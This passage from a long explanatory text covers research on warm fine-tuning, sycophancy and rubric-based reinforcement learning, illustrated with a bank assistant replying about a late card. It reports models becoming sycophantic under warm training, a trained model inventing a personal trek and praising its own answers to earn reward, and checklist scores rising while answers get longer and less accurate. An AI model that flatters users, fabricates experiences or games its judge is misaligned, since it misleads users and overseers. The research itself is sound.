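| GPT-4o | 4.09 | 2.27 | 6.80 | 6.90 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.11 | 9.15 | 13.37 | 13.90 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.69 | 20.84 | 13.16 | 27.54 |

Errors rose by 10 points or more in only a little over a third of the 90 combinations of model, context and belief, and most of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The "10 to 30" range therefore fairly describes the worse results, but not the typical one.

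The table also shows that the finding about sadness doesn't hold for every model. A sad user widened the gap for both Llama models and for Qwen-32B, but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five. Every warm model made more errors than its original, but the conditions that widened the gap varied a good deal between models.

### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, which would lead to more mistakes whatever its tone. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models two standard tests, MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics. On MMLU, Llama-8B lost 8.6 points, but the other four models stayed within about two points of their original scores. No model lost more than three points on GSM8K. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

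These results rule out broad damage, except perhaps in Llama-8B. But a developer relying on these benchmarks could easily miss the problem. MMLU is multiple-choice and GSM8K requires a calculation, so neither gives a model much opportunity to soften an unwelcome answer.

Length was another possible explanation, because the warm models' answers averaged 734 characters and the originals' 877. A longer answer has more chances to include the correct fact, and the researchers had told GPT-4o to accept an answer if any part was right. Each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower, so the 143-character difference would account for only about half a point. After the researchers adjusted for length, warm training still raised the error rate by 6.99 points.

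The most informative control was a set of cold models. The researchers retrained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, this time with replies that GPT-4o had made direct, concise and unemotional. Across conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. If retraining on these conversations were enough to reduce accuracy, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

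The researchers didn't train a cold version of Mistral-Small, the model with the largest loss on plain questions. GPT-4o also had instructions to make the cold replies concise and direct, so they differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. Part of the gap between warm and cold models may therefore exist because training on direct answers helps.

Finally, the researchers put the warm instructions in the system prompts of three models instead of training them. This sometimes lowered accuracy too, so the problem doesn't depend entirely on the rewritten examples. But the effect was smaller and less consistent. On plain questions, the prompt lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4.1 points and raised Llama-70B's by 4.4. Llama-70B's accuracy fell only when a sad user also stated a false belief, by 3.7 points. A model can evidently sound warm without becoming less accurate on every kind of question.

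### What else the warm replies may have taught

The team's rewriting instructions called for "sincere reassurance" and for gentle comfort when information was challenging. GPT-4o could follow these instructions and keep every fact, but still make a correction less blunt. "No, that's a myth" might become "I can see why you'd wonder about that, and it's mostly a myth." A model trained on many such replies could learn to hedge. The check on 50 replies would probably have caught a common fault, but if 2% of the rewrites had made a correction less clear, a random sample of 50 would have had a 36% chance of containing none of them.

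Leaving out refusals, as the researchers did except on Disinfo, may also have inflated the gap slightly. According to the preprint, the original Llama-70B declined to answer medical questions 633 times and its warm version 50 times. If the extra questions that the warm model attempted were harder than average, they would have raised its error rate without affecting the original's. But refusals were too rare to explain the whole effect, and warm training made some models decline more often on some question sets.

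All five models date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues changed them only through supervised fine-tuning and prompts. A large developer would normally add reinforcement learning, which can reward accuracy along with warmth. The researchers acknowledge this but expect many makers of companionship and counselling apps to keep using simple fine-tuning like that in the study. They also note that messages combining a personal disclosure with a factual question may be rare in practice.

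Warmth might reduce accuracy for two reasons. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so models may have learned from human writing to avoid contradicting people when using warm language. Alternatively, human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because fine-tuning could strengthen a habit from either source.

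### The missing control

A cold model shows the effect of removing warmth, but not the effect of training on the same conversations without changing their tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations, using either the original replies or warm rewrites based on Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the tests.

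| Model and test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, TruthfulQA | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Llama-8B, TriviaQA | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1, TruthfulQA | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1, TriviaQA | 49 | 35 | 44 |

Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between casual chat and the kinds of question in the tests, and conclude that warmth isn't the root cause.

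That conclusion is too strong as an answer to the *Nature* paper. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations as that paper did, which may have done enough general damage to hide an effect of tone. In the *Nature* experiment, the cold models trained on the same conversations as the warm ones and lost little accuracy. The tests in the table also use plain questions. Ibrahim and colleagues found almost no loss on plain questions for the same Llama-8B model, but a 13-point loss when the user was sad. The new control does show that a developer can't blame warmth for a fall in accuracy without checking what the same training does at an ordinary tone.

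### Attempts to be warm without the errors

An obvious remedy is to use warmth only where it helps. Shi and colleagues tried this first with prompts. Telling GPT-4o mini to be warm everywhere cut its TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%. A prompt that asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones gave the best TriviaQA score of the eight prompts they tried. With Llama-8B, the prompt for warmth everywhere raised the mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the detailed instructions helped the model reason, but halved the medical reasoning score.

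The researchers then built a training set of 4,803 examples that matched the subjects of their tests. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support, and firm when the user was seeking agreement. Training on either version did much less damage than training on the ChatGPT conversations had. This is partly to be expected, because the examples were chosen to resemble the tests.

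Their results still suggest that training models to be warm everywhere makes them less honest under pressure. On a test of this honesty, training on warm replies lowered Llama-8B's score from 50% to 27%, Qwen3-8B's from 31% to 22% and DeepSeek-R1's from 68% to 55%. Training on varied tones gave higher scores of 42%, 51% and 62%, though the firm replies may have helped as much as the more limited use of warmth. The varied training did not eliminate sycophancy. On a separate test, it raised the share of answers in which Llama-8B resisted the user's view from 3.7% to only 9.6%.

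A related problem is that prompting newer models to be less sycophantic can make them too cold. *FIGS* (2026) describes a test of eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 500 conversations. In most of these the danger was sycophancy, but in 110 the user deserved some support. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. A prompt to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven then failed significantly more often to give deserved support. About half of the new failures were severe. Even a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth increased such failures in two of the four models tested with it.

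A single reply can be made warmer without changing its substance. The bank's plain reply about the late card sounds kinder than the stiff one and contains the same facts, and the experiments in *Science* varied a reply's warmth separately from whose side it took. Separating style from substance in training is harder, because a model has to infer from examples or instructions what "warm" covers. If the examples rarely show a warm speaker contradicting someone, the model may not learn that warmth and disagreement can go together. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest training on warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's responses, but leave open whether this would work.

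### The GPT-6 Luna update

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI aimed for more concise answers and less "overly flattering" language, according to release notes reported in Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. The update also applied to the cheap Go plan, but most paying subscribers get the updated model only after using up their GPT-6 allowance.

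According to Infobae's (2026) summary of OpenAI's safety report, the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures. OpenAI showed these results in a chart, without exact figures. Its error rates were still lower than those of the model OpenAI had offered in August. The report does give figures for length and for two tests of health answers, including HealthBench, which grades answers against written criteria.

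| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length on HealthBench, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The fall on MentalHealthBench is probably not due to chance. The new version's standard error was about 0.97. If the old version's was similar, the fall of 3.05 is a little over twice the standard error of the difference.

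Errors rose both when Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer in the *Nature* experiment and when OpenAI made a model less flattering. These results need not conflict, because OpenAI changed at least two things at once, the flattery and the length of the answers. Suppose the old version made 10 errors in 100 answers, removing flattery alone would have cut this to 9, and shortening the answers alone would have raised it to 13. If the two effects add up, the new version makes 12 errors. Someone comparing only 10 with 12 might blame the change of tone for the increase, even though that change reduced errors.

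Shorter answers could raise an error rate by leaving out a qualification that made a statement true. Cutting correct background would also raise the rate if OpenAI counts errors as a share of all the claims in an answer, since one error in 20 claims is 5% and one in 15 is 6.7%. The drop on HealthBench is harder to attribute to length because the score already adjusts for it, though the adjustment may be imperfect. Further training could also have reduced accuracy whatever its aim, as it did for the models that Shi and colleagues trained on ordinary replies.

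Reducing flattery is also different from removing warmth, since a model can stop calling every question excellent and still be kind to a worried patient. Infobae cites the AI news site Mixed, which pointed out that OpenAI published no comparison of how flattering the two versions were, so the size of the change in tone is unknown. Even a large change may not have improved accuracy, since some of the cold models in the *Nature* experiment did slightly worse than their originals.

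OpenAI could separate the effects of length and flattery by training four versions of the model from the same starting point: one to give shorter replies, one to give less flattering replies, one to do both, and one to do neither. The last should get as much training as the others, but on ordinary replies, to measure any harm from the training itself.

The bank could run a smaller trial before giving its card assistant a warmer voice. It would train one copy on its staff's existing replies and another on warm rewrites of them, then ask both about the late card in messages that express different moods. One message might read, "I'm really upset. I think you cancelled my card because I missed a payment." If the bank didn't do that, the reply should say so, however kindly it is worded.

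## Checklists as rewards for writing and conversation

With a checklist, the bank can mark accuracy and kindness separately. One criterion is whether a reply corrects the customer's mistake, and another is whether it does so kindly. A model judge marks each criterion, and a program adds up the marks to produce a reward. Many developers now use this method to train models on qualities that no program can check.

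Such checklists, or rubrics, come from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by how finely they divide a judgement. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, and an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions, so the judge only has to decide whether a reply has a feature, not how much of it.

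### Adding up the marks

Suppose the bank gives a reply 3 points for acknowledging the delay, 2 for explaining the next step and 1 for using plain words, and gives gushing a weight of minus 2. For a reply $y$ to a request $x$, let $c_j$ be 1 if the judge finds feature $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j\, c_j(x,y) + \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|\,\big(1-c_j(x,y)\big)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

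A reply earns points for each good feature it has and each fault it avoids. Dividing the points by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1. The table applies the formula to the bank's stiff reply about the late card and to a version that adds "We are absolutely devastated to have let you down."

| Criterion | Points available | Stiff reply | Stiff reply with gushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the delay | 3 | 3 | 3 |
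| Gives the next step | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses plain words | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't gush | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward | 8 | 7/8 | 5/8 |

Gunjal and colleagues get the same result by wording each fault as something to avoid and giving it a positive weight. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) instead subtracts the penalty and divides by the positive weights alone, so the two replies would score 5/6 and 3/6. Gushing then removes a third of the available reward instead of a quarter.

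The wording of a criterion about a fault has to match the sign of its weight. One criterion published by Gunjal and colleagues has a weight of −1 but is phrased as something the answer "must not" assume. If a judge marked a good answer as meeting this criterion, a program that applied the −1 directly would penalise that answer. The researchers avoided this in training by giving every such criterion a weight of 0.9.

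The stiff reply gets 7/8 even though it doesn't sound like the bank. Whether training discourages it depends on the other replies in its group. Gunjal and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which subtracts the group's average reward and also divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Early in training, the model might write the plain reply (8/8), the stiff one (7/8), one that ignores the delay (5/8) and one that also omits the next step (3/8). The multipliers are then about +1.17, +0.65, −0.39 and −1.43, so training makes the stiff reply more likely. Once every reply covers the delay and the next step, a group might contain two plain replies and two stiff ones. The plain replies then get a multiplier of +1 and the stiff ones get −1, so training makes the stiff style less likely. A low-weight criterion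 can therefore have a strong effect once the model meets the others.

### Rubrics for medical and scientific questions

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, built rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical criteria and its o3-mini wrote the scientific criteria, both working from a reference answer to each question. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, the rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents in the first four hours, and 4 for explaining why doctors start with a partial correction.

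The researchers trained a small Qwen model, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In one version, the judge marked each criterion separately and a program added up the marks. In another, the judge read all the criteria and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The second version did better overall, but it doesn't record which criteria an answer failed. Compared with training on a judge's overall score without criteria, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of health answers, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

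A smaller experiment gives a better idea of what helped. The researchers trained models on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on another 1,000.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall score from a judge | 23.9% |
| Overall score from a judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
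| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Giving the judge only a reference answer raised the score by almost 8 points. Giving it only a rubric helped about as much, and giving it both added 12 points. The headline gain of 31% therefore comes partly from the reference answers, because it was measured against a judge that didn't have them. The researchers describe the rubric's advantage over a judge that did have them as small but consistent.

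GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers in the main experiment, so the model may have learned that judge's preferences. This can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, where each question has a correct option.

The weights mattered little. The score was 37.2% with labels ranking the criteria by importance and 38.8% without them. Removing the criteria about faults made no difference, but keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. The bank would probably gain more from finding a missing criterion than from debating whether plain words deserve 1 point or 2.

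A fixed list of general criteria, such as concision and correctness, did worse than rubrics written for each question. This is a problem for brand voice, which should stay the same across questions. A criterion such as "tells the customer the card should arrive by Friday" fits one reply precisely, but it concerns content rather than voice. Gunjal and colleagues also hold that factual correctness should outweigh stylistic clarity. They found good evidence that rubrics help models give fuller expert answers, but they didn't test whether rubrics can teach a voice.

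### How far physicians agreed

OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians, with weights from −10 to +10. Physicians also marked whether answers met 34 widely used criteria, so that OpenAI could compare a model judge's decisions with theirs. Agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

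The physicians did not reach high agreement, despite their medical training and a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of their verdicts on 29,511 cases. In 22.5% of cases, physicians reading the same answer disagreed about whether it met the same criterion. They passed 77% of answers overall, so two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance. In 94% of cases there were two markers, and assuming two for every case gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, close to the 0.38 for the bank's two employees.

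Clearer criteria may do little to reduce disagreement between physicians, because differences between criteria accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Most of the variation came from particular combinations of a conversation, an answer and a criterion.

Missing information did make disagreement more likely. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed in only 13.4%. A bank employee would have similar trouble judging whether a reply "apologises when the bank is at fault" if nobody has said who lost the card. Attaching the delivery record would help but wouldn't end the disagreements, since missing information explained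 only about 3% of the variation among physicians.

No physician marked the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't tell whether physicians firmly disagreed or were unsure about borderline answers. Either would affect training. If two judges disagree about whether the bank's reply properly acknowledges the delay, the rewards they give it differ by 3/8, three times the reward for using plain words.

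### Ten thousand rubrics for a less machine-like style

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) from Ant Group and Zhejiang University applied rubrics directly to style. They built more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, models or both, and used them to train a Qwen model on just over 5,000 examples selected from more than 900,000. They called the trained model Rubicon.

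Huang and colleagues trained the model in two stages, teaching it to follow instructions before introducing creative and emotional tasks, because the two aims interfered with each other. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered scores on two tests of following instructions by about 6 points each. Training only on instructions lowered the score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. The final model still lost 1.85 points on IFEval, which tests compliance with word limits and similar rules.

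Across seven benchmarks, Rubicon's average rose from 65.3 to 70.5, compared with 68.1 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Its scores on two creative-writing tests rose by 4.1 and 4.5 points. The biggest gain, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing rather than how well it writes. Without Judgemark, the average gain was 3.9 points.

One rubric describes a style called Plain Narrative, with calm acceptance, understated emotion, concrete details, short, plain sentences and no clichés. As an example, the team asked the model when it had felt most alive. The original model replied that it had no such experiences and asked about the user's. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, under the title "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back". It wrote "My body was a symphony of ache" and described snowflakes that "danced like tiny stars".

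The trained model's answer sounds less like a standard chatbot, but it is hardly plain or understated, and the trek it describes never happened. One example can't show how often the training failed, though the researchers chose this one to demonstrate control over style. The rubric has no criterion for truth, which makes sense for fiction but not for a chatbot answering a question about itself. Huang and colleagues also collected human ratings and report that the standard benchmarks didn't consistently reflect them.

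The model also learned to earn higher rewards without writing better. Huang and colleagues examined answers with unusually high rewards and found the model praising the user's question and praising its own answer. They then gave any answer that did either a reward of zero, whatever its other merits. If the bank treated gushing this way, its gushing reply would fall from 5/8 to 0. They report that the rule made training more stable and allowed longer runs.

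The rule also reflects a choice about style. Huang and colleagues published it in August 2025, with "This is a great question" as its example of forbidden praise. In the same month, OpenAI added "Good question" to GPT-5's replies to make the model warmer. A judge could detect the phrase reliably for either company, but one company would need to penalize it and the other to reward it.

### Which criteria improved most

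A result from Rao and Callison-Burch seems to contradict the idea that style is hard to train. They trained a small Qwen model to meet expert-written yes-or-no criteria for 402 complex requests, with an average of 7.4 criteria per request. Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers. The model improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, but continued to fail some criteria about content and facts.

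The evidence for this pattern is thin. The researchers grouped the criteria by keyword and tracked them in a small sample of answers. The average score on 81 test requests rose only from 0.756 to 0.795. The higher score came from the best of ten versions saved during training, so the gain would probably be smaller on new requests. With new answers and GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, the gain was 0.023, which could easily be chance.

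The pattern is still plausible. A model can usually shorten its sentences or adopt a formal tone without learning anything new, but 50 steps of training on a few hundred requests are unlikely to teach it a fact it doesn't know. The imitations of novelists also showed that models can learn a good deal of style.

But the criteria cover only the aspects of style that somebody has written down as yes-or-no questions. The bank could train a model until every reply used plain words and contractions and never gushed, and an experienced employee might still find the replies unlike the bank's. Rao and Callison-Burch's result is therefore evidence that models can be trained to follow written style instructions, but it is little evidence about whether they can learn the part of a voice that people recognise and can't describe.

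A written criterion is useful only if the judge can apply it. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 invented chatbot conversations labelled for six qualities. It matched the label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. For qualities with several levels, such as naturalness, it chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one level. It identified 70% of the answers labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too long, so a company that used it to reward concision would fail to penalise most overlong answers. A language model produced the labels, so the percentages may differ with human labels.

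The bank could test whether a model has learned its voice or only a list of criteria by writing 20 style criteria and training on ten of them. Improvement on the other ten would suggest that the model had learned something broader than the criteria it was trained on. The bank should also ask employees who haven't seen the criteria to choose between replies from before and after training. If the scores on all 20 rose but the employees had no preference, the criteria would have left out what they recognise as the bank's voice.

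### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Some researchers have the judge compare answers instead of giving each one an absolute score. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that the quality of creative writing is relative, so a comparison is more reliable than a score. They also found that models trained on conventional reward scores learned to write too much and to append explanations of how well they had met the request.

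The Alibaba team trained a judge on pairs of texts for which people had stated a preference. The judge writes principles suited to the request, criticises both texts and gives each a score from 0 to 10. Only the order of the scores counts. During training, the writing model produces 16 answers to a request, and the program picks one at random as a temporary reference. An answer gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't. The program discards the request if 13 or more of the 16 results are the same, because the model can learn little from such a lopsided result.

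Jia and colleagues considered using the best answer from an earlier round as the reference, but the model would soon produce better answers. A random answer from the current group improves as the model does.

They compared this method with training on a reward model that scores one answer at a time. A separate reward model, which closely matched human judgements, graded answers to 211 writing requests. The original Qwen model scored 1.23, the model trained on scores got 2.83, and the model trained on comparisons got 3.84. The score-trained model's answers were 45% longer, and its explanations of its own work were about seven times as long.

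The score-trained model also began to produce gibberish, yet it scored 8.87 out of 10 on the public test WritingBench, the highest of the nine models. Rubicon's 4.5-point gain was also on WritingBench, so it deserves some caution.

The less accurate judge produced the better writing model. It picked the text people preferred in 57.5% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the judge that gave single scores. A judge slightly better than a coin toss can still guide training if its errors are mostly random, because they partly cancel over many comparisons. A consistent bias, such as always favouring long answers, doesn't cancel, and the writing model can learn to exploit it. The judge that made comparisons also wrote out its reasoning, which the other didn't, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from comparing.

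The human evaluation was less decisive. The team took another model, already trained on example answers, and trained it further both ways. Human judges preferred the comparison-trained version in 28 cases and the score-trained one in 18, and rated the remaining 120 as equal. A split of 28 to 18 could easily happen by chance. The comparison-trained version beat the starting model 47 to 13, which is much stronger evidence of improvement.

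*Tournament Style RL*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, describes a method in which a judge compares each new answer with the same small set of reference answers. The researchers collect these answers, which vary in quality, and rank them before training. The reward is the share of them that the new answer beats. If the bank used five past replies and a new one beat four, the reward would be 0.8, and one mistake by the judge would change it by only 0.2. The method did better than existing ones on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the results blind agreed.

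Once a model learns to beat all five of the bank's fixed replies, it gets 1.0 every time, and the reward no longer distinguishes a good answer from a better one. If the opponents are drawn from the model's own answers instead, the average win rate stays near a half however much the writing improves, so the bank can't tell from the reward whether training is working. *RRC* (2026) favours opponents from a separate reference model, because their quality doesn't change during training.

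Ranking a whole group has a different drawback. *ArenaRL* (2026) runs a tournament among a model's answers and spaces the rewards evenly by rank, so four answers get 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Four almost identical answers would get the same rewards as four very different ones.

One advantage of comparison for brand voice is that an employee can choose the reply that sounds more like the bank without stating a rule. A model judge can do the same only if it knows the voice. Otherwise it will choose the reply it considers better written, which may sound least like the bank. The bank could give the judge its criteria along with the replies. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) does this for research reports, with a judge that picks the best of several candidates using a weighted rubric.

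The bank could also show the judge a reply by its best writer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested reference answers in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, using 11 model judges that had to pick the answer people preferred. The judges averaged 79.1% accuracy with a reference answer and instructions for using it, and 73.7% with the team's own prompt without a reference. They averaged 77.7% when told only to choose the answer closer to the reference in meaning and style. Most of these references came from GPT-4o, and the tests mainly measured how well answers followed instructions. Choosing the closest match might work better for a brand voice, but the bank would need to test that against its own employees' preferences.

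## Checklist scores that rise while answers get worse

The stiff reply scores 7 out of 8 on the bank's checklist, so a high score doesn't guarantee a reply that sounds like the bank. Training can make this problem worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, which also produced *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific checklists and found that scores could rise while the answers got worse.

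A checklist score can be too high because the judge misapplies the checklist or because the checklist omits something that matters. A better judge would fix only the first problem. The bank's judge is wrong if it accepts "Thank you for your patience" as an acknowledgement of the delay. But if a 600-word reply about a late card gets full marks because no criterion mentions length, the judge has applied the checklist correctly and the checklist is at fault.

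### Measuring the judge's mistakes

The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 scientific ones. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o mini as a weak judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run, as a strong judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers with the same checklists and instructions, and its verdicts were never used in the reward, so any gap between its scores and the training judge's came from the judging. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

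Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly passed since the previous check. They then calculated what share of these the panel rejected:

$$E = \frac{\sum_j w_j N_j J_j}{\sum_j w_j N_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is a criterion's weight, $N_j$ is 1 if the judge has newly passed it, and $J_j$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it.

| Subject | Weak judge, start to end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
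|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

The rising share of wrong passes under the weak judge doesn't by itself prove that the model was learning to exploit it. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 39 new criteria at every check. If the number of real improvements falls from 61 to 21, the share of wrong passes rises from 39% to 65%, even though the model has become no better at fooling the judge.

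The HealthBench scores are stronger evidence. When the medical model was trained with the weak judge, its HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% in 200 steps, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The score the weak judge gave it kept rising until about the end of training. When trained with the strong judge, the model finished at 31.6% on HealthBench. Larger Qwen models trained with the weak judge showed a similar rise in wrong passes.

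Such a panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the checklist in its system prompt, then measured how much less likely those answers were without the checklist. This gap should narrow as the model learns to follow the checklist unprompted. The gap closely tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and under the weak judge it stopped narrowing partway through training.

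In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 out of 1 when the checklist was in its prompt. The model trained by the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without the checklist. A medical checklist contains much of the answer, so a developer couldn't supply one for each new question. But the bank's criteria for voice are the same for every reply, so it can put them in the system prompt and should test how well that works before paying for training.

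### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to describe the reason for each of the training judge's 53,447 errors, and a smaller model to sort the descriptions. The table pairs one of their examples of each type of error with an invented one from the bank.

| Error | Share | Example from the study | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion wanted at least three items, each explained; the judge accepted several without the explanations | The reply says when the card will arrive but not how to pay until then, and the criterion asks for both |
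| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The answer made a recommendation but left out the required reason for it | The judge takes "We've sent a new card" as an admission of fault |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The judge accepted a related concept in place of the one required | The judge accepts "We understand your frustration" as an apology |

The judges made these errors even though their instructions said to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The bank could avoid some of these errors by splitting compound criteria. Loose matching is harder to prevent in judgements of tone, where sympathy and an apology may differ by a few words.

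### When better judging isn't enough

The researchers then compared the model's answers to 500 medical questions before and after training with the strong judge. When the panel had the checklists, it chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without them, the same three models chose the original model's answer on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
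|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The strong judge limited the damage. The overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, but by only 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. Even the best trained model, the science model with the strong judge, won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

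The likely cause is that the checklists mainly rewarded adding content. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts and disclaimers, and under 9% to things it should avoid. After training, the medical model met 42.5% of the criteria for inclusion, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the criteria for avoidance, down from 51.6%. Scores for safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Scores for style and communication, the criteria closest to the bank's, rose only from 54.2% to 59.9%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

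The fall in accuracy doesn't show that the medical model's individual claims became less reliable. The panel had no checklist for these ratings, but its instructions based the accuracy score on the number of errors and favoured a short, correct answer over a long one with several mistakes. An answer nearly three times as long will usually contain more errors even if each claim is just as reliable. As the model met more of the criteria for inclusion, its answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false did not rise. Counting errors is still reasonable, because a patient who receives more false claims has more errors to act on.

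### Why adding up points favours saying more

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the scores for separate criteria. In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion earns the same points regardless of the rest of the answer. A model that misses a difficult decision can therefore make up the points with easy advice. A longer answer also has more chances to meet a criterion, and the extra material loses no points unless another criterion penalises it.

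The researchers checked this before training by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, risky test added 0.3. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9, about as much as rephrasing an answer changed it, so a model could drop that advice, mention one more item and still score higher.

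Training raised the model's score on HealthBench's criteria for each question from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether an answer is appropriate for the user. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of them was not to bury the advice to seek emergency care in a wordy answer.

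A length limit didn't solve the problem. It made answers 42% shorter but left the appropriateness score at 27.1. The reward still favoured filling answers with easy points.

### Criteria that must hold together

The remedy proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is a protocol-level rubric, which gathers the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of it:

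$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, so one failure reduces the product for group $k$ to 0. $W_k$ is the group's total weight. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", and an answer that triggers it gets no credit for that group, whatever else the answer contains.

Suppose the bank groups its two criteria for content, worth 5 points, and its two for voice, worth 3. The stiff reply gets the points for content but loses all 3 for voice because it fails the criterion for plain words. Its reward falls from 7/8 to 5/8, while the plain reply still gets 8/8, so the penalty for stiffness triples. But the version that is both stiff and gushing also gets 5/8, so adding gushing to an already stiff reply no longer lowers the reward.

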